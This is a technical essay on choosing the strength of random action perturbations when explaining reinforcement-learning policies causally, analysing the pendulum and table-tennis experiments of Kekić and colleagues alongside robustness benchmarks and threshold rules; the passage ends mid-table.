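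Applying this to the pendulum requires a value for $s$. The slides by Kekić and colleagues report average returns of −30.38 and −28.01 for pendulums that start in two different quarters of the circle, each with a standard error of 0.04. If those averages come from the test set, which holds a tenth of the ten million episodes, each quarter contains about 250,000 episodes and $s$ is about 20. If they come from all the episodes, $s$ is about 63. The table uses 20 and ignores the clipping of torques:

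| σ (newton metres) | Standard error of one step's effect, per newton metre, with 10 million episodes | Episodes for the same precision as at 1.45, linear effect | Episodes for the same precision as at 1.45, curved effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 0.0044 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.725 | 0.0087 | 40 million | 160 million |
| 0.145 | 0.044 | 1 billion | 100 billion |

Cutting σ to a tenth would raise the compute needed for the pendulum data on linear effects from 150 to 15,000 core-hours. For table tennis, halving σ would raise it from 3,400 to 13,600 core-hours.

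The last column matters because many effects on a well-trained policy are curved. If the policy's torque at some step is already the best available, the slope is zero, and a small shift δ in either direction lowers the return by an amount proportional to δ². The standard error of that curvature is $s/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2\sqrt{N})$, so halving σ requires sixteen times as many episodes to keep the same standard error. A torque that is consistently too high or too low does leave a slope, because a shift in one direction improves the return. Kekić and colleagues found such a slope in one of their pendulum policies, which would do better with more negative torque. As σ shrinks, important actions that the policy gets right therefore become undetectable sooner than its consistent mistakes do. This distinction is only approximate on the pendulum, because the best torque for the whole episode may not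 be the best for the return over steps 76 to 200.

In a simulator, the experimenter could reduce the noise instead of raising σ. One way is to run every episode twice from the same start with the same random numbers, with and without the perturbations, and analyse the difference in return. If the two returns have correlation ρ, the squared standard error is $4(1-\rho)$ times what it would be for the same number of unpaired episodes, or one twenty-fifth at ρ = 0.99. Pairing works best with small perturbations, because the two episodes then stay alike. The method of Kekić and colleagues draws fresh noise for every episode, so it does not use pairing.

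### What repeating a sequence buys

Kekić and colleagues ran each sequence 100 times, but they could have run ten million episodes with a different sequence in each. The two designs estimate a linear effect equally precisely. Averaging over $m$ episodes of each sequence reduces the noise to $s/\sqrt{m}$, so with $n$ sequences the standard error is $s/(\sigma\sqrt{nm})$, which depends on $n$ and $m$ only through the total number of episodes, $nm$.

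Repetition can even reduce precision. Suppose the fitted map misses part of what each sequence does, and that the missed part has a standard deviation of $q$ across sequences. Repeating a sequence doesn't average this error away, because it is the same in every repeat. The squared standard error becomes

$$\frac{q^2 + s^2/m}{n\sigma^2}.$$

If $q$ is a tenth of $s$, the design with 100 repeats has about twice the squared standard error of ten million different sequences.

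The method needs the repeats because its loss uses variances for each sequence, which can't be estimated from a single episode. The penalty on non-Gaussian shapes needs them too. With 100 episodes, the estimate of $s$ is accurate to about 7% if returns are roughly Gaussian.

With repeats, an analyst can also measure the causal signal before fitting any maps. The group averages, each taken over 100 repeats, have a variance of $\kappa s^2 + s^2/100$, and the analyst can estimate $s^2$ from the variation within groups and subtract $s^2/100$. If returns are roughly Gaussian, 100,000 groups would be enough to detect a κ as small as about 0.0001, and a pilot with 1,000 groups would be enough for about 0.001. Detecting κ this way would establish that the perturbations change the average return, but not which steps are responsible.

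### Weak perturbations as weak instruments

Economists and geneticists address a related problem with instrumental variables. An instrument is a source of variation that affects an outcome only through the variable under study and is unrelated to the noise. A random shift in torque is an instrument for the torque. Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, treat experimental perturbations of genes as instruments. For a single effect, their formula for the variance of the estimate reduces to the residual noise variance divided by the product of the number of observations and the variance that the intervention produces in its target. Without clipping, a torque shift produces a variance of σ² in the torque, which gives the standard error above.

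Han and colleagues simulated networks of 50 variables with 5 to 100 samples per intervention to test how accuracy depends on the amount of data. Most methods improved with more data, though the gains were smaller beyond about 50 samples. The researchers did not vary the strength of the interventions, but their formula implies that doubling the spread an intervention produces in its target would help as much as quadrupling the number of samples.

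Weak instruments can bias an estimate as well as making it imprecise. Suppose an analyst wants to know how late torque affects the return, and fits a line through the group averages of the two. The groups differ because of the perturbations, but also because of noise left over after averaging, and this leftover noise carries the misleading correlation between large late torques and low returns. If the perturbations affect the return only through the late torque, then with very many groups the fitted slope is

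$$\frac{m r\, b_{\text{causal}} + b_{\text{corr}}}{m r + 1},$$

where $b_{\text{causal}}$ is the true effect and $b_{\text{corr}}$ is the slope among episodes that share a sequence. The ratio $r$ is the variance in late torque that the perturbations produce, divided by its variance within a group.

With 100 repeats, the true effect has 99% of the weight at $r = 1$, half at $r = 0.01$, and only 1% at $r = 0.0001$. Running more sequences doesn't change these weights, so the analyst would get an increasingly precise estimate of the wrong number. Only more repeats or stronger perturbations would increase the true effect's weight.

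The ω-map largely avoids this bias, because the experimenter drew the shifts at random and knows them exactly. The τ-map is more prone to it, because it relates the return to states and actions that the noise also affects. The consistency loss penalises a τ-map that captures only the misleading correlation, but the penalty shrinks as the signal gets weaker. A model that captures none of the perturbations' effects on the return has a loss of at least about κ/2, or 0.005 when κ is 0.01. Sampling error in groups of 100 episodes adds about 0.025 to the loss of even a perfect model. That amount is nearly the same for every simple map, so averaging over many sequences can still reveal the difference in loss. But a very flexible map can lower its loss by fitting the sampling error.

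### Changing the strength when the answer is known

Most of the artificial tests of the method used strong perturbations. In the main test of the nonlinear version, Kekić and colleagues built ten random systems with nine candidate causes each, and gave both the shifts and the noise a standard deviation of 1. With ten million shift vectors and 1,024 samples for each, the maps converged to the known solution. The shifts and the noise were also equally large in the earlier linear tests. For the rolling ball, the parameter that sets the size of the random velocity shifts was 2.5 times the one that sets the noise.

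In the nonlinear paper, Kekić and colleagues tested the effect of strength by generating systems with three variables and drawing the shifts with a variance of 0.1, 1 or 10, while leaving the exogenous noise unchanged. They trained the maps with and without the normality penalty, compared them with the known solution, and averaged the results over ten systems. Recovery of both maps was worst at a variance of 0.1 and best at 10. The penalty improved recovery substantially at 0.1 but made little difference at 1 or 10. Without it, the distribution of $Z$ in one of the weakly perturbed systems had several peaks, although the correct $Z$ was Gaussian.

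Kekić and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the low signal-to-noise ratio. But lowering the variance of the shifts also narrows their range, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If it used as many samples as the main test, about ten billion, the standard error of a linear effect would be about $s/32{,}000$ even at a variance of 0.1, so too few samples would be an unlikely explanation for the failure. The narrow range is a plausible alternative. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as in the main test, it took a variable more than 1 unit from its average in 32% of samples, while shifts with a variance of 0.1 were that large in only 0.16%. The shifts would then have revealed little about the shape of the τ-map far from the centre. Kekić and colleagues also say elsewhere in the paper that the penalty helps when the shifts cover too little of the range of the noise.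 Repeating the weakest setting with more samples would help settle the matter, since extra data would help much more with a low signal than with a narrow range.

The penalty may not help with real policies, because it adds no information about causes. It favours maps that make $Z$ Gaussian, and the correct $Z$ is Gaussian by construction in these artificial systems. For a pendulum that either gets upright in time or doesn't, the natural cause might have a distribution with two peaks, and the penalty would then push the τ-map away from it.

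The experiment also can't show when a perturbation is too strong. In these systems the target is a weighted sum of the noise and the shifts, however large the shifts are, so a shift of 10 has exactly ten times the effect of a shift of 1. The systems also have no policy whose behaviour could change. Stronger perturbations therefore only make the maps easier to learn.

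## What it means to preserve a policy's behaviour

With a trained policy, stronger perturbations also change how the agent behaves. Kekić and colleagues write that their chosen strength preserves the policy's "core behavior patterns", but they don't define the phrase. It could refer to any of four things:

- the policy function, which turns each observation into an action
- the actions the agent carries out
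- the distribution of visited states, meaning how often the agent passes through each situation
- the return

Adding noise to a policy's actions doesn't change the function its network computes. The network has the same parameters at a σ of 5 as at a σ of 0.01, and it responds to any given state in the same way. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the action as the policy's output before the noise, so the noise counts as a change in the environment's dynamics, and changes in the visited states and the return are consequences. An analyst could equally treat the noise as part of the policy, which would then be a different and more random function, though the episodes would be the same. Requiring the function to be preserved therefore can't limit σ, because any σ meets that requirement under the first description and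 only zero meets it under the second.

At any σ above zero, the executed action differs from the policy's choice by the shift, and the policy's later choices also change because it reacts to different states. An analyst could cap the size of these changes, but the cap wouldn't show whether they matter.

The visited states matter more to the explanation, because the τ-map is learned from the states and actions of perturbed episodes. If the perturbed pendulum spends much of its time in positions that the unperturbed one never reaches, the map will partly describe those positions. Even one push can change behaviour a great deal. In Déletang and colleagues' maze, the agent without memory usually missed the correct end after a push, although its policy function was unchanged.

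### Equal returns from different behaviour

The return is the easiest of the four to measure, but an agent can earn the same return in different ways. Suppose a pendulum hangs motionless at the bottom and the policy treats left and right alike, so it outputs no torque there. A single shift to the right starts the pendulum swinging, and the policy then brings it upright. An equal shift to the left produces the mirror image of that episode, in which every angle, angular velocity and torque has the same size but the opposite sign. The reward formula squares all three, so the two returns are identical.

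Even the distribution of visited states can stay the same after such a change. If half of a large set of these pendulums swing up in each direction, reversing the direction of every swing changes every episode but leaves the distribution the same.

Real policies may not be this symmetrical. Kekić and colleagues found that one of their pendulum policies did better when swinging clockwise, so reversing its direction would change the return.

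*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where task success and similarity to human muscle activity had to be measured separately. The study used a simulated human body driven by hundreds of muscles, and added a learned correction to the muscle commands of a controller trained to imitate human movement. The body walked successfully in every test with or without the correction, but the correlation between one thigh muscle's simulated activity and human recordings rose from 0.69 to 0.80 with it. On stairs, the correction raised the success rate from 0 to 100%, while the average correlation over 12 muscles rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

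### How feedback hides a perturbation

A policy that reacts to its surroundings partly undoes each shift. The simplest example has one variable, $x$, the distance from a target position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + \delta_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -K x_t.$$

The policy's action $u_t$ pushes back towards zero, and the gain $K$ sets how hard it pushes. The shift $\delta_t$ has standard deviation σ, and $w_t$ is exogenous noise with standard deviation $v$. Substituting the policy into the first equation gives

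$$x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + \delta_t + w_t, \qquad c = 1 - K.$$

Once a shift has moved $x$, each step multiplies the remaining displacement by $c$. After ten steps, 35% of the displacement is left if $c$ is 0.9, but only 0.1% if $c$ is 0.5.

Once the system settles, the variance $V$ of $x$ is the same from one step to the next, so $V = c^2V + \sigma^2 + v^2$. Solving for $V$ shows that the perturbations contribute

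$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1 - c^2}.$$

The policy's own action is $-K$ times $x$, so its variance rises by $K^2$ times as much:

| Gain $K$ | $c$ | Variance added to the state | Variance added to the policy's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.26σ² | 0.05σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 0.33σ² |
| 1 | 0 | σ² | σ² |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.33σ² | 3σ² |

The added variance in the state can't fall below σ², because the policy can't respond to a shift until the next step. Raising the gain towards 1 keeps the state steadier by changing the policy's actions more, but above 1 the policy overcorrects and the state becomes less steady again. A perturbation can therefore change the actions a good deal while leaving the visited states almost the same.

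Suppose the reward at each step is $-x^2$ and σ is 1. Over 100 steps of the settled system, the perturbations lower the average return by 526 when $c$ is 0.9 and by 133 when $c$ is 0.5. Stronger correction also makes the return vary less between sequences of perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 24 when $c$ is 0.5, compared with 224 when $c$ is 0.9. Because strong feedback reduces the effect of perturbations, a robust policy's return degrades little but also gives little signal about what causes it.

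The noise determines how much harder this makes the signal to detect. If $w_t$ is the only noise, feedback suppresses its effect on the return just as much, and the causal signal κ is one third at σ = $v$ whatever the gain. But a policy can't control some variation. A robot arm playing table tennis, for example, can't change the path of the incoming ball before hitting it. If such variation adds noise with a standard deviation of 200 to the return in the example, and σ and $v$ are both 1, κ is 0.26 when $c$ is 0.9 and 0.014 when $c$ is 0.5.

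If the return barely changes as σ rises, we therefore can't tell from the return alone whether the actions don't matter, or whether they matter a great deal and the policy is correcting every error in them.

### Why an optimal policy gives no free signal

Ideally, some σ would produce a clear signal and cost almost no return. For an optimal policy there is no such σ. Write $J(i)$ for the average return under a sequence of shifts $i$, so that $J(0)$ is the average return without shifts. The argument has three premises:

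1. The policy is optimal, including against policies that act differently at different steps. Adding a fixed sequence of shifts to its actions produces another such policy, so $J(i)$ is never greater than $J(0)$.
2. The policy's actions lie inside their limits, so a small shift in either direction takes full effect.
3. $J$ is smooth around zero, so it has a slope there for each shift.

Suppose the slope for the shift at step 10 were 0.3. A small positive shift at that step would then raise the return, which contradicts the first premise. If the slope were −0.3, a small negative shift would raise it. The slope must therefore be zero, and the same reasoning applies to every step. What remains is the curvature:

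$$J(i) \approx J(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, i^{\top} H\, i.$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvatures. Its diagonal entries describe how quickly the return falls as each shift grows, and the others describe how pairs of shifts interact. For independent Gaussian shifts of strength σ, the average loss of return and the standard deviation of $J(i)$ across sequences are

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H), \qquad \text{spread} = \sigma^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H^2)},$$

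where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The spread is the signal, since the method learns from differences between sequences. Doubling σ quadruples both quantities and leaves their ratio unchanged.

If 75 shifts matter equally and don't interact, the spread is 0.16 times the loss. A σ that lowers the return by 10 units then gives a spread of 1.6. With a standard deviation of 20 from exogenous noise, one of the earlier estimates for the pendulum, κ is about 0.007. Increasing σ would raise κ but also lower the return further, because in this case the perturbations reveal which actions matter only by making the policy do worse.

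Slopes of zero don't prove that a policy is optimal. In the feedback example, the system is symmetrical around zero, so small shifts have no first-order effect on the average return even when $K$ is 0.1. A gain of 1 would give a much higher return. Fixed shifts can show that actions are consistently too high or too low, but not that the policy reacts too weakly.

### Where the argument fails

Most trained policies are not optimal. If some slopes differ from zero, the spread has a part proportional to σ, while the loss from curvature is still proportional to σ². Halving σ halves that part of the spread and cuts the loss to a quarter. An analyst with enough episodes can therefore find consistent mistakes while lowering the average return only slightly. The pendulum policy that would do better with more negative torque makes such a mistake. Random shifts may even improve a suboptimal policy's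 average return.

Some training methods give up return deliberately. Entropy regularisation rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, and a setting called the temperature controls the size of that reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports tests of policies trained this way on the pendulum and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The policies were trained without external noise, but the tests added uniform random noise to each policy's most likely action. Policies trained at higher temperatures earned lower returns but were more robust to the noise. The return an analyst measures may also differ from the one that training maximised, as it does on the pendulum.

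The second premise fails when an action is at its limit. Suppose the best torque at some step would exceed 2 newton metres, so the policy outputs 2. An upward shift has no effect, and a downward shift lowers the return by an amount $g$ per newton metre. For small σ, the average loss from this step is $0.40g\sigma$ and the spread is $0.58g\sigma$. Both are proportional to σ instead of σ², but their ratio is still fixed, so here too the analyst can't get more signal without a proportionally larger average loss.

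The third premise can fail in table tennis. When the robot returns the ball, its reward is

$$\max\!\left(1 - (d/3)^{3/4},\, -0.2\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the landing point and the target. This has a sharp peak at $d = 0$. Near the peak, halving the landing error reduces the loss by only 41%, compared with 75% for a smooth curve. Averaging over many different incoming balls rounds the peak off, so the argument can still apply to the average return if the shifts move the ball by much less than its usual scatter.

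### What action noise does to trained policies

Robustness benchmarks measure how much return trained policies lose when perturbed. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train policies on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose actions range from −1 to 1. In one set of tests, they trained policies without noise, then added Gaussian noise to their actions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* tabulates the resulting returns.

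*SafeExplorer* (2026) also reports returns on HalfCheetah, for a method that combines a main policy with a recovery policy. Its agents trained with the noise present, so they could adapt to it.

| Standard deviation of action noise | Return of PPO policy trained without noise | Return of *SafeExplorer* agents trained with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,751 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | – | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 3,790 | 2,813 |
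| 0.15 | 3,072 | – |
| 0.20 | – | 1,863 |

The PPO policy lost 34% of its return at a σ of 0.10 and 47% at 0.15. The loss grew slightly less than in proportion to σ; growth in proportion to σ² would have brought it to 77% at 0.15. This may be because a σ of 0.10 is already too large for the second-order approximation, or because the policy often acts at its limits, where the loss is proportional to σ even when σ is small. Two noise levels aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

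The agents that trained with noise still lost 39% of their return at 0.10, and their average number of falls rose from 164 to 388. The 9% loss at 0.05 is hard to distinguish from chance, because returns without noise had a standard deviation of 1,062 across ten training runs.

Perturbing a policy infrequently can still lower its return. Gu and colleagues perturbed the actions of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, only every 50 steps, and the return kept falling as they raised the noise strength from 0.01 to 0.1.

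On the muscle-driven body, by contrast, added action noise seems to have caused few extra failures for the two algorithms designed for bodies with many muscles, DepRL and DynSyn-SAC. Ou and colleagues tested policies on 22 tasks with Gaussian action noise of up to 0.20, again with actions limited to between −1 and 1. Their robustness score, from 0 to 100, is the average success rate over that range of noise. DepRL scored 53.1 and DynSyn-SAC scored 46.7. Their average success rates in the training environment, which has some noise of its own, were 48.4% and 52.0%.

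PPO scored only 3.1, but it succeeded in just 3.4% of episodes in the training environment, so the low score isn't a sign of fragility. Success is also a coarse measure, because a body that staggers but stays up can count as a success, whereas the HalfCheetah return falls as soon as the runner slows down.

These results make it risky to reuse a σ from one task in another. The strength estimated earlier for the pendulum is about 0.7 on the same scale, and Kekić and colleagues report that performance only begins to fall significantly there. On HalfCheetah, a seventh of that strength reduced the return by a third. Part of the difference may come from timing. The pendulum's perturbations stop after step 75, before the counted rewards begin, while the HalfCheetah policy ran with noise throughout.

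### Bounding the loss in advance

An exact formula relates the lost return to the effects of single shifts. Take a policy with no randomness of its own, and let $Q_t(s, a)$ be the average return still to come if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then follows the policy without perturbations. The average return lost at strength σ is

$$J(0) - J_\sigma = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t)) - Q_t(s_t, \pi(s_t) + \delta_t)\big],$$

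where $J_\sigma$ is the average return with perturbations and the states $s_t$ are those that the perturbed agent visits. Each term is the cost of one shift, assuming that the policy handles everything afterwards undisturbed. In the feedback example, a shift δ costs $\delta^2(1 + c^2 + c^4 + \dots)$ on average, or $\delta^2/(1-c^2)$, which matches the variance found above.

Suppose that changing an action by one unit never changes the remaining return by more than $L$. The average size of a Gaussian shift is 0.8σ, so the loss over $T$ perturbed steps is at most $0.8L\sigma T$. If the policy is optimal, its actions are inside their limits, and the curvature of $Q_t$ in the action never exceeds $h$, then the loss is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}h\sigma^2T$. Both $L$ and $h$ are difficult to find because they have to hold in every state the perturbed agent might reach, including states the unperturbed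 policy never visits.

Another bound compares how two policies choose their actions. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, take it from trust region policy optimisation, a training method that limits how far each update can change a policy:

$$|\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})| \le C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

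Here η is the expected return, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$. $L_{\text{old}}$ is an estimate of the new policy's return based on the states the old policy visits, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To apply the bound to action noise, an analyst would treat the noise-free policy as the old one and the noisy policy as the new.

The bound is too loose to be very useful for choosing σ. In its standard form, $C$ is $4\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where ε is the most by which any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average choice. If γ is 0.99, σ is 0.1 and the policy's own actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is only 0.0004. But $C$ is nearly 40,000ε, so the bound still allows the estimate to be wrong by 15ε. For a policy with no randomness of its own, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information.

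### Randomising only the actions that do not matter

Cheng and colleagues design the perturbation to preserve the return. They train a second network, the mask, which takes the state as input and determines whether the agent follows its policy or takes a random action. They train the mask to keep the return as close as possible to the original while randomising at least a set share of the actions. The steps where the mask leaves the policy in control are the important ones.

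In the video game Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle almost anywhere without losing the point while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to arrive. The mask preserves the return in such a game, but not the actions or the visited states.

Across ten tasks, including the pendulum, the masked agents' average returns differed from the originals by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% at most. When the researchers attacked the Pong agent at the 10% of steps their method ranked most important, its winning rate fell by 84.9 percentage points. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends heavily on when it occurs. A single σ used throughout an episode has to be small enough for the most sensitive steps, even if the policy could tolerate much larger shifts at other times.

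An analyst could raise σ at the unimportant steps without losing return, but the method of Kekić and colleagues would learn nothing from those shifts because it learns from changes in the return. The mask avoids this problem because its explanation is the set of steps it can randomise. It identifies the important steps, but doesn't show whether a larger or smaller action would have been better.

The earlier *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) identifies important steps without perturbing anything. It fits a model that predicts the final reward from recorded episodes, and takes the importance of each step from the model's weights. Its results can therefore reflect misleading correlations in those episodes. Cheng and colleagues compared *EDGE* with the mask by forcing the agent to take random actions during the steps that each method ranked highest. Randomizing the actions at the mask's top-ranked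 steps changed the final reward more in all ten tasks.

A mask that preserves the return can still miss important states. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the positive and negative effects of important states can cancel out within an episode. If a random action at one step gains as much reward as a random action at another step loses, the return stays the same, and the mask can mark both steps as unimportant.

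## Using a loss of performance to choose the strength

Kekić and colleagues chose σ by measuring how much it reduced performance. On both tasks, they ran trained policies at a range of strengths and plotted the average reward per episode against σ, which gave a degradation curve. On each curve they marked the σ "at the threshold where increased perturbation begins to significantly degrade policy performance", and used that strength for the causal analysis.

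The rule appears only in a figure caption and is absent from the slides from the April 2026 conference. The July 2025 version of the paper gives neither a percentage of lost reward nor a significance level. "Significantly" could mean that the drop is statistically detectable or that it is large enough to matter, and these readings can lead to very different strengths.

A shaded band around each curve extends one standard deviation of the reward across episodes on either side. It shows how much episodes vary, not how precise the average is. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, the lower of the earlier estimates for the pendulum, and each point averages 10,000 episodes, the band extends 20 on either side but the standard error is only 0.2. A statistical test would then clearly detect a drop of 5 that is easy to overlook in the plot.

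The plotted reward may also differ from the return used in the causal analysis, which for the pendulum covers only steps 76 to 200. A whole episode includes the swing-up, so perturbations that only delayed the swing-up could lower the plotted average even if the return over those later steps stayed the same.

Kekić and colleagues seem to have applied the same perturbations to both of their pendulum policies. In their slides, the torque axes of the policies' ω-maps have identical limits, and two separate sets of random shifts would almost never match to two decimal places at both ends. But the policies behave differently: one often lets the pendulum tip over and has to swing it all the way round again. Each policy has its own degradation curve, so a σ at the threshold for one may be too strong or needlessly weak for the other.

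### Turning the rule into a procedure

To make the choice reproducible, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Fix everything except σ: the return, the steps to perturb, the correlation between shifts, and whether the policy's own randomness stays on.
2. Before looking at any results, set the degradation threshold, which is the loss of return beyond which a perturbation counts as too strong.
3. Run the policy without perturbations and at several strengths, each a fixed multiple of the last, up to one at which it clearly fails.
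4. Use the same starting states at every strength, and the same standard Gaussian draws multiplied by σ, so that luck affects all the strengths alike.
5. Find where the loss first crosses the threshold, test more strengths just below that point, and take the largest that stays within the threshold.
6. Measure the loss at the chosen σ again with new episodes, because a strength can pass the first time by luck.

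This takes little computation compared with the causal analysis. Running 10,000 episodes at each of ten strengths gives 100,000 in total, or 1% of the number that Kekić and colleagues collected per policy. At their speeds, that would take about 1.5 core-hours for the pendulum and 34 for table tennis.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E2*, part of an online set of criteria for causal claims about mechanisms, calls for at least seven perturbation strengths. Under this criterion, a real mechanism should also have a threshold below which the effect is negligible. That doesn't fit a loss that grows smoothly from zero, because even a weak perturbation then has some effect, and the analyst must decide how small an effect counts as negligible.

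### An action with a known effect

An artificial example allows an exact comparison of different thresholds. Suppose the experimenter perturbs a single action, and a shift δ changes the return to

$$Y = g\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2 + \varepsilon,$$

with $g = 1$, $h = 2$, and exogenous noise ε with a standard deviation $s$ of 5. The policy makes a consistent mistake here. A constant shift of $g/h = 0.5$ would be best, and would raise the average return by 0.25. Random shifts average zero, so the first term cancels and the average loss is $h\sigma^2/2$, which equals σ².

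One possible threshold is the smallest σ at which the drop is statistically detectable. If the analyst runs $n$ episodes without perturbations and $n$ at each strength, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The expected drop reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% significance level, when

$$\sigma^2 = 1.96\, s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

This gives a σ of 0.66 with 1,000 episodes per strength and 0.21 with 100,000. The policy is the same, but 100 times as many episodes lower the chosen σ by a factor of about 3.2. If the loss were proportional to σ instead, as it can be when the policy acts at its limits, the factor would be 10. With unlimited episodes, any loss is detectable, so the chosen σ falls to zero.

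Measuring the curve more carefully therefore leads to weaker perturbations and a less precise explanation. Repeating the procedure could also easily give a different σ, because a drop whose expected size is 1.96 standard errors reaches significance in only about half of experiments.

A fixed tolerated loss avoids this. If the analyst accepts a loss of 0.25, σ should be 0.5 however many episodes there are. More episodes only help to locate that value. To guard against sampling error, the analyst can require the upper confidence limit of the loss, and not just its estimate, to stay below 0.25. More episodes then allow a larger σ. With a one-sided 95% limit, typically no strength would pass with 1,000 episodes per strength, while 10,000 would allow a σ of about 0.37 and a million would allow 0.49.

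Toxicologists made a similar change. They traditionally reported the highest tested dose with no statistically significant harm, which tends to make a chemical look safer in a small study than in a large one. In the newer approach, they fit a curve to the results from all the doses and estimate the benchmark dose, which causes a chosen amount of harm, along with its lower confidence limit.

The analyst still has to decide how much loss to tolerate and justify that choice in terms of the task, because a percentage can be misleading. The pendulum's average return was about −29, and 5% of that is 1.5. Adding 1 to the reward at each of the 125 counted steps wouldn't change the policy's behaviour, but the average would become 96 and 5% of it would be 4.8. The analyst could instead take a percentage of the gap between the trained policy and a baseline, which doesn't depend on where the designers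 put the zero of the reward. A pendulum that hangs motionless has a return of about −1,234 over those steps, so 5% of the gap is 60. But a loss of 60 would triple the policy's shortfall from a perfect score.

Looking for a bend in the curve seems to avoid both the sample-size problem and the arbitrary tolerance. It may also be what most people do when they choose a point by eye. One common method draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and takes the point where the curve is farthest from it. In the example, with strengths tested up to $\sigma_{\max}$, the vertical gap is

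$$\sigma\sigma_{\max} - \sigma^2,$$

which is largest at $\sigma = \sigma_{\max}/2$. The bend is always halfway along the range that the analyst happened to test. Other methods look for the point of greatest curvature, but its position can depend on the units of the axes and on whether the σ axis is logarithmic. A bend is informative only if the policy's response really changes there, for example because it starts to fall over.

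| Threshold | Conditions | Chosen σ |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable drop | 1,000 episodes per strength | 0.66 |
| Detectable drop | 100,000 episodes per strength | 0.21 |
| Tolerated loss | Loss of 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bend | Strengths up to 2 | 1 |
| Bend | Strengths up to 4 | 2 |

Of these, only the tolerated loss depends on something the analyst can defend in terms of the task.

### Where precision peaks

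The same example shows what each strength would buy. Suppose the analyst estimates $g$ by fitting a straight line to $N$ episodes, each with a new shift. The exogenous noise contributes $s^2/(N\sigma^2)$ to the variance of the estimate, as before. The curved term adds an error of its own, because a straight line can't represent it. After the line's intercept absorbs the average of that term, the part left over is $-h(\delta^2 - \sigma^2)/2$, and its contribution is

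$$\frac{h^2}{4}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2(\delta^2-\sigma^2)^2]}{N\sigma^4} = \frac{2.5\,h^2\sigma^2}{N},$$

since the expectation for a Gaussian is $(15 - 6 + 1)\sigma^6$. Altogether,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{2.5\,h^2\sigma^2 + s^2/\sigma^2}{N}.$$

With 10,000 episodes, this gives:

| σ | Average loss of return | Standard error of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
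| 1.26 | 1.59 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.068 |

At a σ of 0.05 the perturbations barely reduce performance, but the standard error is as large as the effect. Precision peaks near a σ of 1.26, where $\sigma^4 = s^2/(2.5h^2)$. Beyond that, increasing σ adds more error from the curvature than it removes from the noise, so a σ of 2 gives a less precise estimate and also reduces performance more.

A tolerated loss of 0.25 rules out the peak and limits the strength to 0.5. This limit does little harm here, because the effect is still about ten standard errors from zero. Raising the strength to 1.26 would cut the standard error by less than half and multiply the loss by more than six. The analyst could instead reach the same precision at 0.5 with about 32,000 episodes, which is usually the better choice in a simulator.

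The best σ depends on the design of the experiment, so a formula for it applies to only one design. If the analyst used the 10,000 episodes to run 100 sequences 100 times each, the repeats would average away most of the noise but none of the error from the curvature. The best σ would then fall to about 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.18.

The peak also depends on fitting a straight line. If the analyst fits the curved term too, the error from the curvature disappears and the standard error is $s/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, which keeps falling as σ grows and reaches 0.025 at a σ of 2. The nonlinear method of Kekić and colleagues is closer to this case because it can represent a curved effect of each shift. But its ω-map misses any effect of one shift that depends on another, and the resulting error also grows with σ. The fit doesn't guarantee that the policy will tolerate the most precise σ.

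### Curves that give no clear threshold

The example has a smooth curve and a policy with something to lose. Real curves can be less helpful.

The design of the pendulum experiment limits how far the return can fall. At worst, the perturbations leave the pendulum in a bad position at step 76, with 125 undisturbed steps to recover. Clipping also limits the effect of very strong shifts. The degradation curve must therefore level off as σ grows, and a tolerated loss above that level would allow every σ.

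When the curve is flat from the start, the loss of return sets no upper limit on σ. The analyst then needs another limit, such as a maximum change in the executed actions or in how often the agent visits each state. Within that limit, a sensible choice is the smallest σ that gives a strong enough causal signal. It also helps to plot the spread of returns. If the average stays level while the spread grows, the perturbations may be helping in some episodes and hurting in others. A flat curve also does not guarantee a stable explanation, because the sign of an effect can reverse as σ grows while the average return stays the same.

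Return sometimes rises with σ before it falls, because noise can keep a policy from repeating a mistake. The analyst must then decide whether to measure the loss from the return at σ = 0 or from the peak. The return at σ = 0 is the more natural reference because people will use the policy without noise. But the threshold may then lie well beyond the peak, at a strength where the agent gets its usual return by behaving differently.

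A sudden collapse causes the opposite problem. Imagine a walking robot that falls if any one of 100 independent shifts exceeds 1 unit in either direction, and is otherwise unaffected:

| σ | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

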